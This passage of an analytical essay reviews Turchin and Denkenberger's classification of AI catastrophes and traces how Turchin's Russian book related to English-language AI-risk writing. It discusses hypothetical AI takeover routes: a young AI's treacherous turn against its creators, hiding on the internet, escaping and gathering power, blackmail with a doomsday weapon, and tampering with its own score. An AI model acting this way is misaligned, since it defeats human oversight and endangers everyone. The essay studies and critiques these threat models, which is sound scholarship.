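The argument works better for an AI that pursues a score it can alter. It could set the score to its maximum and ignore everything else, which Turchin and Denkenberger compare to drug addiction. It could also keep adding memory to hold a larger score, which might endanger everyone nearby. They cite as a precedent Eurisko, a 1980s program with a rule that interfered with its internal measure of value. Eurisko shows that a program can corrupt its own score, but not that a program would stop because it had lost faith in its goals.

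Both works also compare the question with Alan Turing's halting problem. Turchin and Denkenberger infer from Turing that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. Turing proved the narrower claim that no single method gives the right answer for every program. For many particular programs, we can still prove whether they will halt.

Turchin took his estimate of how soon an AI might halt from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which hostile AIs cease all visible activity about ten years after their creation. He defended using fiction to explain an idea, but a novel is not evidence for the ten-year figure. If takeoff lasted weeks, ten years would also be more than enough time for a hostile AI to kill everyone. Halting is therefore mainly a danger with an AI that people want to keep running.

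A reader of *A Map* made this point without drawing on philosophy. If a friendly AI controlled all the robots, humanity could be in danger if the AI halted for any reason. The reader's example was a nearby supernova that destroyed the electronics. Turchin and Denkenberger list more ordinary causes. Radioactive decay might flip one bit in the description of the AI's goal, the AI might lose control of its surroundings while restarting to install a new version of itself, or a mistake by its first programmers might lie dormant for years.

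If that AI were running the world, critical infrastructure, brain implants and defences against other AIs could all fail at once. Military drones might keep operating without supervision and start wars. Turchin and Denkenberger hope a superhuman AI would design itself a "safe mode". They also suggest a decentralised design, like the internet's. This would survive individual faults better but make conflict between its parts more likely.

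### Could an AI doubt its own existence?

The last of the three ideas concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no conscious experience. Some philosophers argue that such beings are impossible. Turchin suggested that an AI using the same logic might be unable to tell whether it existed or was only possible, since its calculations would give the same result in both cases. This doubt might make the AI halt or turn people into zombies.

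An AI that seriously doubts whether it exists should still carry on as before. If it does exist, acting serves its goal and halting does not, and if it doesn't, nothing is lost by acting.

The danger to people is more plausible and does not depend on this doubt. An AI that didn't understand or value consciousness might replace people with computer copies that behaved like them but felt nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger are inconsistent about how likely this is. They call the risk low when discussing human-level AI, because many people think such zombies are impossible. But when discussing benevolent AI, they say it could be a likely outcome if the AI lacks consciousness or its creators deny that consciousness exists.

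Their reason for the low estimate is also weak. A zombie has the same physical make-up as a person, but a computer copy runs on different hardware, so a copy might have no experiences even if zombies are impossible.

### The two axes of the 2018 classification

Turchin and Denkenberger published their article in *AI & Society* on 3 May 2018. They define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, and sort the possible catastrophes in a grid. One axis is the power of the AI, which generally grows with time and so suggests how long people have to prepare. The other is agency (whose decisions or mistakes cause the catastrophe), which suggests whom to watch or regulate.

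The power axis has three main stages. Narrow AI performs particular tasks and cannot improve itself. Young AI is slightly more capable than people, has begun to improve itself and must fight for its survival. Mature AI has taken over the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy. Turchin and Denkenberger present young AI as the new element and divide it into smaller steps. These begin with the first self-improvement, followed by a "treacherous turn", when the AI rebels against its creators, then a period of confinement and another of hiding on the internet.

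The classification takes its dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers, which gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. About a tenth of those researchers expected it as early as 2023. The classification dates the stage at which an AI controls the Earth to around 2100.

The order of the steps is less certain than the grid implies. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage, because it doesn't have to spend resources on hiding or fighting. It might therefore skip confinement and hiding, and rebel only once it was a superintelligence with a large infrastructure. People who had prepared for a weak AI that had escaped would then face a much stronger one that they had helped to build.

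On the agency axis, people can cause a catastrophe by mistake, on purpose, or by accepting a small risk for personal gain. An AI can cause one because it has a bug, has goals unrelated to human values, misunderstands those values, or obeys malicious people. Several agents can also cause one together, as in an arms race. The remaining columns cover AI systems that only give advice or serve as tools, and catastrophes that happen because nobody built an AI to prevent them.

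One of Turchin and Denkenberger's own examples shows how hard it is to assign a cause. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They first use the case to illustrate human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Later they say the accident clearly calls for improving the AI's ability to recognise pedestrians. Both explanations are reasonable, but they belong in different columns and lead to different precautions. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that accidents usually combine several errors, but they advise concentrating on the main contributor.

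### Catastrophes at each stage

Turchin and Denkenberger give more attention to computer viruses than to any other danger of narrow AI. Such a virus would not understand the world as people do, but it might be superhuman at finding security flaws or writing deceptive emails. It could read someone's correspondence and send a colleague a message in the same style, with an attachment that looked like a new draft of an article. It could then spread to cars, aircraft, home robots and factories.

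They don't think a virus that affected only one kind of system would cause extinction. The danger comes from one virus that can infect almost everything, or from many viruses released together. If viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could adapt, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines. In a variation, ransomware uses the money it extorts to pay people to improve it, so it could become more capable even though it couldn't redesign itself.

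Narrow AI could also harm people without attacking them. AI-designed entertainment and drugs might become so addictive that people stopped having children, or an automated economy might gradually leave them with no role. Turchin and Denkenberger say they will not discuss technological unemployment, but it has its own entry in the grid.

A young AI is dangerous mainly because it has to act quickly, since its owners may switch it off and another team may soon finish a rival. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that at this stage an AI that aims to make paperclips and one that aims to help people would behave almost identically, because both would first need to survive and gain power. The helpful one would choose a gentler method only if this did not endanger its eventual success.

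They support the claim about hurry with a calculation. They assume about a hundred teams, evenly spaced over two years, so a new AI appears about every seven days. A week may be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive lead, so it might start a nuclear war or release a simple biological weapon to stop the others.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of teams and their spacing. The paper also says that there are around ten main players, and ten evenly spaced teams would be 73 days apart. The leaders may be further apart than the average. If a hundred finishing dates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, the gap between the first two would average about two months.

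A young AI would also have a strong reason not to kill everyone too soon. It would run on computers that people built and electricity that people supply, and it would need robots to replace those people first. Turchin and Denkenberger partly recognise this in another scenario, where the AI enslaves a few people to build its infrastructure.

An AI might cause harm through advice alone while it is still confined. The paper borrows an example from the Polish writer Stanislaw Lem, in which people ask a machine how to stop population growth. The machine recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each product activates a gene, and the two genes are dangerous only in combination. The machine is looking for the best way to do what people asked and has no goal of hurting anyone.

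The best-known danger from a mature AI is the paperclip maximiser, which uses people as raw material. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers believed, because it could have many reasons to keep them alive. But it might ignore them. If it left for space and built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, the Earth would go dark. It might also stop people from building another AI, which would leave them unable to control engineered diseases.

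Two AIs with good intentions could also fight each other. One might care only about people and the other about all living things, and each might see the other as evil. People could probably live under either one, but might not survive a war between them. This is one of the paper's most useful scenarios because it shows that two teams could each build an AI that was safe on its own and still cause a catastrophe.

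### New risks and orphaned ones

Turchin and Denkenberger describe three scenarios as new or underexplored: bioterrorists' use of narrow AI, threats from young AI, and late-stage halting. They also think researchers have neglected AI viruses and wars between AIs. Most of Turchin's readers already knew about halting, which came from someone else's blog and was on his map in 2015. The paper's contribution was to put it in a journal alongside better-known dangers.

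The paper calls a risk "orphaned" if someone once proposed it but current scientific discussion leaves it out. This might happen because another risk became more fashionable, or because rival groups of researchers ignored each other's work. The paper doesn't identify which of its entries are orphaned, though Lem's adviser, from a 1964 book, would be a good candidate.

A third reason researchers drop a risk is that somebody showed it wasn't real. A classification that aims to include everything will bring back refuted dangers along with neglected ones unless someone checks why researchers dropped each one.

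### When is the danger greatest?

Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the danger peaks between the appearance of the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI or a group of AIs gains global power. To explain why the danger rises, they cite Yampolskiy's view that AI failures will become more probable and more serious over time. Their description of the young AI as under pressure and equipped only with crude weapons also supports a rise. They say the danger later declines because an AI seems unlikely to halt at a late stage.

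That reason isn't enough. Halting is only one danger that follows a takeover, and the paperclip maximiser is another. An AI with the wrong goals would be most able to kill everyone once nobody could resist it. The claim is more convincing if "danger" means the point when people lose their last chance to prevent a catastrophe, rather than when they die.

Where the danger peaks also depends on whether it is measured per week or over a whole stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that takeoff lasts ten weeks with a 1 per cent chance of extinction each week, and that the following 50 years have a 0.5 per cent chance each year. The weekly danger is about a hundred times greater during takeoff, but the total is about 10 per cent for takeoff and 22 per cent for the later period. Turchin and Denkenberger give no figures of either kind and leave the relative probabilities of the risks to future work.

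### What changed between 2008 and 2018

The table below compares the main routes. For 2008, it separates the book from Turchin's article on SETI and his September post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog. The 2015 column follows the text that accompanied the diagram. That text explains only some of the diagram's entries, so a route missing from the text could still have been on the diagram. In the last column, "added" means added since the 2015 text.

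| Route | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write a self-improving AI with the wrong goals | SETI article; unknown for the book | Kept | Kept |
| An AI escapes and gathers power | SETI article; unknown for the book | Kept | Kept and divided into steps |
| People run a program sent by aliens | SETI article; unknown for the book | Probably kept | Changed: the alien program defeats a mature AI |
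| AI destroys a refuge from inside | Book | Not in the text | Dropped |
| Machines take the place of people | Book, for a single bunker | Not in the text | Extended to the whole economy |
| Someone builds a doomsday weapon | September post, by a state; unknown for the book | Not in the text | Changed: an AI builds it for blackmail |
| AI fails before self-improvement | Unknown | Present, as unlikely | Expanded |
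| A well-meant goal contains a mistake | Unknown | Present | Expanded |
| AI halts | Unknown | Present | Kept, as improbable |
| AI doubts that it exists | Unknown | Present | Kept |
| AIs go to war with each other | Unknown | Not in the text | Added |
| Nobody builds an AI to control other dangers | Unknown | Not in the text | Added |

The evidence for the 2015 entry on alien programs is slight. A reader of *A Map* pointed out that "alien" was misspelled and was told it had been corrected, so the word was probably on the diagram.

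The treatment of weak AI changed most. In 2015 Turchin thought failure before self-improvement was unlikely to cause extinction, but the 2018 paper has a long section on such failures. It omits Goertzel's question about whether bad goals come first and no longer offers halting as an explanation for the Fermi paradox.

The doomsday weapon is the clearest example of Turchin reusing older material. In 2008 he feared that a weak state might build one to deter a stronger enemy. In the 2018 scenario, a young AI takes the weak state's place and threatens to destroy humanity unless people give it control. Turchin and Denkenberger add that even a benevolent AI might make this threat if it valued the future it could create enough to accept a large chance of killing everyone.

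### Other ways to sort AI dangers

Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy also has two axes. As Turchin and Denkenberger describe it, one separates dangers that arise before an AI goes into use from those that arise afterwards. The other separates causes inside the AI from outside ones, which may be deliberate, accidental or environmental. They call it a similar grid with "lower resolution". Having fewer categories can be an advantage, because a company can tell whether its product is in use yet but may find it hard to tell whether an AI has begun to plan a rebellion.

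Turchin and Denkenberger mention Barrett and Baum's use of fault trees to combine failures of the AI with failures of the protections against it. Engineers draw a fault tree by starting with the accident and working backwards through everything that must go wrong. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI to acquire harmful goals, escape, and avoid being stopped. If the first has a 20 per cent chance, the second a 30 per cent chance given the first, and the third a 50 per cent chance given both, the chance of catastrophe is 3 per cent. Another safeguard that worked half the time would reduce this to 1.5 per cent.

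Turchin's 2008 book deals with combined dangers, and a fault tree suits these better than a grid because it shows which failures must happen together. It can also produce a probability, if someone can estimate the probabilities of the parts. But it is a poor way to discover dangers, because whoever draws it must already know what to include. A sensible approach would be to use Turchin and Denkenberger's grid to find routes to catastrophe, then draw fault trees for those that look serious.

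A more recent paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), covers only events that kill all or almost all humans and classifies them by who, if anyone, intended the killing. An event is either unintentional or intended by a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or an AI.

They illustrate each of the five categories with a story. In the story for the unintentional category, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, and solar panels replace farmland until most people starve. In the story about states, armed drones enforce red lines that governments have programmed into them, and each automatic response triggers another. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a disease for which only its employees have a vaccine.

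These categories cover every possible case, because someone either intended to kill or didn't. An event that fits more than one category goes into the first that applies. Turchin and Denkenberger's grid may not cover every case. But even a complete set of categories can include events nobody has thought of, and "unintentional" covers a huge variety of accidents. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, so their scheme excludes the addictive drug in the 2018 paper.

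Sorting by intention can separate cases that need the same remedy. An AI with no regard for people might kill them all intentionally, to stop them from interfering, or as a side effect of shading the Earth while collecting sunlight. Better goals would prevent both, and the 2018 grid puts both under AI that doesn't share human values. Sorting by intention is more helpful when the killers are people, because watching a state is very different from watching a small terrorist group.

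### What does a long list prove?

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude from their several dozen scenarios that no single solution can make AI safe. The conclusion is convincing for solutions that work at only one stage. Better antivirus software would not stop a superintelligence, for example, and a criminal could still use narrow AI to design a virus even if there were a perfect method for giving a superintelligence good goals. Even a complete ban on AI would leave people without its help against other dangers.

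Critch and Tsimerman similarly say that humanity has to avoid all five of their categories to survive, and that each calls for different measures. They call the first claim a tautology, and it would be true even if all five were extremely improbable.

The number of routes is very weak evidence of how probable a catastrophe is. Thirty independent routes give a total probability of about 3 per cent if each has a 0.1 per cent chance, and about 96 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance. An author can also add routes by dividing one scenario into several, such as hacked cars, hacked aircraft and hacked factories, without making any of them more likely.

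The list doesn't show how much a single remedy would achieve, either. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent. If thirty routes contribute equally, blocking one barely changes the total. If one route accounts for nine-tenths of the risk, blocking it reduces the total to about 1 per cent. Other dangers would remain, as Turchin and Denkenberger say, but it would make sense to put most of the effort into blocking that route.

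They also argue that the number of failures they found suggests that more remain to be found. The rate of discovery would be better evidence than the number. A biologist who has found 50 species in a forest should expect many more if she is still finding a new one every day, but few if she has found none in the past month. By this standard there is some reason to expect more failures, since Turchin and Denkenberger were still adding routes in 2018. But an imagined scenario, unlike a discovered species, may not correspond to anything real.

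A list of scenarios is most useful for answering people who can't see how AI could kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman wrote theirs for people who respond to warnings about extinction by asking, "But how?" One sound scenario is enough to answer that question, but several make the answer harder to dismiss, because a critic who finds a mistake in the scenario about drones still has to deal with the one about farmland. To claim that a catastrophe is likely, someone would also have to estimate how often each scenario would happen despite efforts to prevent it.

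## How much did the book and the English-language field take from each other?

Turchin took a great deal from English-language writers, and most of what he wrote about AI in 2008 goes back to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The Lifeboat Foundation lists five texts that he translated into Russian while still working on the book. Yudkowsky wrote two of them, one on AI and one on errors in judging risk. Bostrom wrote two, one on existential risks and one on the Doomsday argument, and co-wrote the fifth, "How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?", with the physicist Max Tegmark.

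The English-language field took much less from the book than it gave. Its researchers got to know Turchin, linked to his later papers and wrote with him, but there is little sign that they used the 2008 book.

### What the translations brought in

Turchin did not necessarily accept the conclusions of a paper he translated. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often events outside human control, such as the decay of empty space into a more stable state, destroy whole planets. Earth's survival is poor evidence on this because of the observation selection effect, so they looked at when Earth formed. If such events were frequent, few places would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such events happen less than once in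 a billion years, which makes the chance in any one century less than one in ten million.

Turchin used the same fact in "Is SETI dangerous?", but to argue that other civilisations could have appeared long before ours. He was also much gloomier than Tegmark and Bostrom about natural disasters, some of which he thought might be overdue. His view is compatible with their limit, which applies only to events that would destroy the planet whatever its inhabitants did, and not to a volcano or a climate that people might disturb. Turchin seems to have valued the paper's method, which is to ask what observers could and could not have seen, more than its reassuring conclusion.

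Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks was more useful to Turchin. The Russian version, *Угрозы существованию человечества* ("Threats to the Existence of Humanity"), credits him as translator and keeps Bostrom's list of more than a hundred references. They include Leslie's book on the end of the world, Moravec's *Mind Children*, an early work by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, and a design for a self-reproducing space probe. Moravec and self-replicating robots both appear in Turchin's SETI article, although he says he thought of the danger himself before he found the authors who had anticipated him.

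The translation also gives a clue to what the book's title means. One of Bostrom's four categories of existential risk is the "shriek", in which humanity reaches an advanced stage of development but achieves only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a note, he suggests that the 150,000 deaths the world then suffered every day might be part of such a disaster, if a good future has to include many of the people then alive. Turchin's Russian version calls this a "potentially global catastrophe", so in at least one place he used "global catastrophe" for what Bostrom would call an existential disaster. One note can't settle what the title means, but it suggests that the book's "global catastrophe" is closer to Bostrom's existential risk than to the broader subject of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, which has a similar title in English.

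Bostrom's paper already contains an AI that kills people as a side effect. Someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Turchin's alien program turns the same matter into a radio transmitter. He changed the AI's origin and goal, but people die for the same reason in both stories.

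In his notes, Bostrom also discussed a theme of Turchin's later work, the benefits and dangers of technologies of control. He thought they were worth promoting on balance, but warned that dictatorships could use them, and he recommended the writer David Brin's idea that everyone should be able to watch the agencies that watch them. Turchin's preferred plan of 2018 relies on worldwide surveillance, and he worried about who would run it. He had translated a paper that raised this worry, but it is an obvious one, so we can't show that he got it from Bostrom.

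### Yudkowsky's chapter and Turchin's article

Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the Oxford volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". The volume came out on 3 July 2008, nearly three months after Turchin posted "Is SETI dangerous?", so Turchin must have relied on the draft that Yudkowsky had put online. Comparing the article with the chapter shows which parts of the article were Turchin's own.

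Turchin's AI takeover scenario comes almost entirely from Yudkowsky, including its timing and the AI's use of mail-order biology. But Turchin left out much of the argument that supported these conclusions. For example, he assumed that a self-improving AI would keep its original goal, whereas Yudkowsky argued for this by pointing out that Gandhi would not have wanted to become someone who wanted to commit murder.

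Yudkowsky also argued that an AI might improve suddenly after years of slow progress. He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction died out or grew depending on whether each neutron led on average to slightly less or slightly more than one further neutron. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, a chain that starts with one improvement will end after an average of about 1,700 in total. If the figure is 1.0006, the expected number of improvements grows without limit. The two systems might look almost the same from outside at first.

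The comparison shows that a sudden change is possible, but not that it is likely. Uranium atoms are all alike, whereas an AI may use up its easy improvements first, so that the ratio falls over time. Someone who had read only Turchin's article would find the fast takeoff presented as a premise, with neither the analogy nor the means to question it.

Turchin also simplified Yudkowsky's account of how people could get an AI's goals wrong. Yudkowsky separated technical failure, where the program doesn't do what its makers intended, from philosophical failure, where it does what they intended but they intended the wrong thing. He illustrated technical failure with a story, perhaps apocryphal, about a neural network that the American army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise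 the weather. Turchin's 2008 article has a single catastrophe in place of these two failures, but his 2018 classification separates an AI with a bug from one that misunderstands human values.

The best part of the SETI article, on what happens when many groups receive the same message, also closely relates to the chapter. Yudkowsky divided plans for reducing risk into those that need everyone to cooperate, those that need a majority, and those that a single determined group can carry out. He thought plans needing everyone were unworkable. Turchin's scenario is a detailed example, in which humanity is safe only if every group with a copy of the program decides not to run it.

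Turchin's main remedy, a delay in running any alien program, fails Yudkowsky's test because it would work only if everybody waited. Hiding the discovery of a signal does better at first because only the discoverers have to act, but it also needs everyone's cooperation once the secret is out.

Turchin's clearest addition to Yudkowsky's work concerns motives. The chapter warns against what Yudkowsky called the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because nobody has explained why it would want to build any. The same objection applies to the idea that an AI would turn the solar system into a transmitter.

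Yudkowsky warned readers not to assume that an AI would share the drives of evolved animals, because an AI that people write has no evolutionary history. Turchin had an answer for a signal that had passed through many civilisations. He argued that selection favours the programs that spread best, so such a signal would have something like an evolutionary history. He didn't borrow this reasoning from Yudkowsky's chapter.

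Yudkowsky had already discussed one important way that dangers combine, the link between AI and nanotechnology. Extremely powerful computers built with nanotechnology could let people create an AI by brute force, without understanding it well enough to make it friendly. He also thought that a successful Friendly AI could help with other dangers, hence the word "positive" in his title. So Turchin inherited the idea that AI could be both a threat and a remedy. The question of how AI would affect a bunker full of survivors, which he asked in the book's passage on refuges, is much more his own.

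### What English-language researchers took from the book

Listings of Turchin's book are the easiest evidence to find, but also the weakest. The Future of Humanity Institute has an entry for the book, and the Lifeboat Foundation links to it. Both had a personal reason to list it, since Bostrom directed the Institute and Turchin advised the Foundation, and a listing doesn't show that anyone there used the book.

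The preface is better evidence of contact than of influence. The Institute's entry for Bostrom includes nothing of what he wrote. A second entry for his preface, posted on the Institute's website on 16 December 2015, seven years after the book, has no comment on it. A preface can recommend a book's argument, or it can introduce the subject to a new audience without taking a position on the argument. Bostrom's name would have shown Russian readers that an Oxford philosopher took the subject seriously, but it doesn't show whether he learned anything from the book.

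Baum's *Bibliography* (2011) is a better test. Seth Baum, whose work on double catastrophes Turchin later recommended, compiled this list of 115 general works on global catastrophic risk that July, partly because he thought people underestimated how much had been written. He left out most works on a single danger, so neither Yudkowsky's chapter on AI nor Turchin's SETI article would have qualified. *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* covers many dangers and fits the list's scope, but Baum did not include it.

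Baum's list includes more than forty entries from 2008 or later, a dozen of them articles from a single 2009 issue of the journal *Futures*, so he did not overlook recent work in general. He also searched well beyond academic journals, since the list includes a *Slate* article about a feature that let readers choose how the United States would end. He said that he had probably missed some literature and asked for suggestions. The omission therefore shows that Baum, despite looking hard for such books, had not come across this one or had not thought to include it. It is not evidence that he read the book and found it wanting.

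Turchin made little of the book when he wrote about AI for English-speaking readers. He didn't list *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* among the sources for his 2015 map of AI failures. It's more likely that he thought of the book's AI scenarios as other people's ideas, and credited the people he had got them from, than that he left it out because it was in Russian. He did credit another Russian source, the blog hitthelimit. Modesty may also have played a part.

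An influential book should also appear in histories of the field. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) contains a history of AI safety by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) covers the wider subject. If a historian credited Turchin's book with a particular idea, that would be stronger evidence of influence than any number of listings. Omission would be weaker evidence against influence, because a short history has to leave out most books.

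Turchin's later English papers have reached a wider audience. Bookforum, an American magazine about books, linked to two of them in an undated round-up about the end of the world. One was on the dangers of extraterrestrial intelligence, and the other was his 2018 paper on prevention in the journal *Human Prospect*. They appear near Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" and a journalist's case for taking AI seriously. The links are only a small sign of interest, but they came from a general magazine with no connection to Turchin.

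By 2019 Turchin was also writing with some of the field's best-known members. "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" has 14 authors, including Turchin, the economist Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Yampolskiy. The first author is Baum, whose bibliography eight years earlier had not mentioned Turchin. The paper describes four courses that civilisation could take in the distant future. It could stay much as it is, suffer a catastrophe, be transformed by technology, or spread into space.

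The paper shows that Turchin had joined the field, but not that his book had influenced it, because an author list doesn't show who contributed which idea. Some of the book's material did reach English-language journals through him. In the 2008 passage on bunkers, he discussed submarines and quarantined islands as places where people might survive. He and Brian Green later developed both ideas, in a 2017 article in *Futures* on underwater refuges and a 2019 article on islands. Anyone who cites those articles may be passing on an idea from the book without knowing it. The book's influence is much harder to trace for AI, where his later papers had many other sources.

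### How Russian readers received it

In Russia the book was easier to get and did not need translating. URSS published a printed edition in Moscow in 2010, and academic writers have cited it. One reference list from 2023 puts it first and also includes his 2012 book with Batin. The other works on the list are mostly about population, economic growth and the future of civilisation, and none is mainly about AI. They include *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that used a computer model to argue that the world economy could not expand for ever. For at least some Russian readers, then, the book belonged to an older discussion of global problems, and its long treatment of AI was not the main attraction.

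The translations appeared in a similar setting. Bostrom's paper on existential risks is on a website commemorating the physicist Sergei Kurdyumov, who worked on synergetics, the study of how order arises in complex systems. The paper appears there under "Philosophy and synergetics", which is a sensible place for it because people who study complex systems are interested in how one failure leads to another. But this audience was very different from the programmers and philosophers who were reading Yudkowsky in English.

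A Russian specialist in global security could still overlook Turchin's book. Igor Kefeli's *Асфатроника* ("Asphatronics", 2020) proposes a new science of global security, and has chapters on the "dark side" of artificial intelligence and on whether natural or artificial intelligence will win. Kefeli's introduction doesn't mention Turchin's book, though it seems an obvious one to cite. He does cite "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" there, and says the rest of his work will concentrate on two of the paper's four trajectories, catastrophe and technological transformation.

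So Turchin's name appears in the introduction only in a footnote, in Latin letters, among the 14 names on an English-language paper. Kefeli summarises the paper at some length, including its advice to rely more on description than on measurement when thinking about the distant future, because civilisation might change so much that present ideas of economic production, security and quality of life would lose their meaning. He doesn't tell his readers that one of its authors is a Russian who had written a book on the subject in their language.

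Kefeli's case shows that Turchin's work could reach a Russian academic through English, though it is only one case, and Kefeli may have known the book and not needed it. A journal article with well-known co-authors may have carried more weight than a book by an independent writer, even in Russia.

The Russian readers most interested in AI could also get the same ideas directly from Yudkowsky, because volunteers at lesswrong.ru have translated many of his essays. LessWrong readers in Moscow saw Turchin's map of AI failures before English speakers did, but it was a one-page diagram that came seven years after the book.

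### Why did the book have so little effect in English?

Language is the best-supported explanation. All 115 entries in Baum's bibliography have English titles, so a Russian book was unlikely to be included, whatever its quality. When Turchin began writing papers in English, people linked to them and he found co-authors.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, though. The papers were also shorter than the book and published in journals, and many more people were interested in extinction by 2018 than in 2008. Any of these differences could have helped the papers. Language also can't explain why Kefeli's introduction cites the English paper and not the Russian book.

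Self-publication is a weaker explanation. Baum's list includes an unpublished critique of the Doomsday argument by Hanson, an unpublished draft by Bostrom and an FAQ page, so he didn't require works to be formally published. But these came from people he already knew of, and anyone could read most of them online for free. A university press does much to help an unknown author find readers. Turchin had no such help with the Lulu edition, which may also have appeared too late for a bibliography of July 2011.

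The main evidence about the translation's quality is Turchin's own dissatisfaction with it, which explains why he turned to articles. No review or complaint shows that readers tried the Lulu edition and gave up, and it would also have few citations if hardly anyone had opened it.

The remaining explanation is that English-speaking readers already had similar books. General surveys by a single author included Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) and Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004), and Vaclav Smil's *Global Catastrophes and Trends* came out in the same year as Turchin's book. For AI, they had Yudkowsky's chapter in the Oxford volume. A researcher writing about the danger of an AI that orders proteins by post would naturally cite Yudkowsky, who came up with the scenario.

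If the book's chapter on AI drew on Yudkowsky as heavily as the SETI article did, its overlap with English-language work explains well why the AI material was neglected. Overlap explains much less well why the book's work on refuges and combined dangers was neglected, because less had been written on those subjects by 2008. But readers could only learn that those parts were new by reading the book, and someone who expected a Russian summary of Yudkowsky and Bostrom had little reason to read it.
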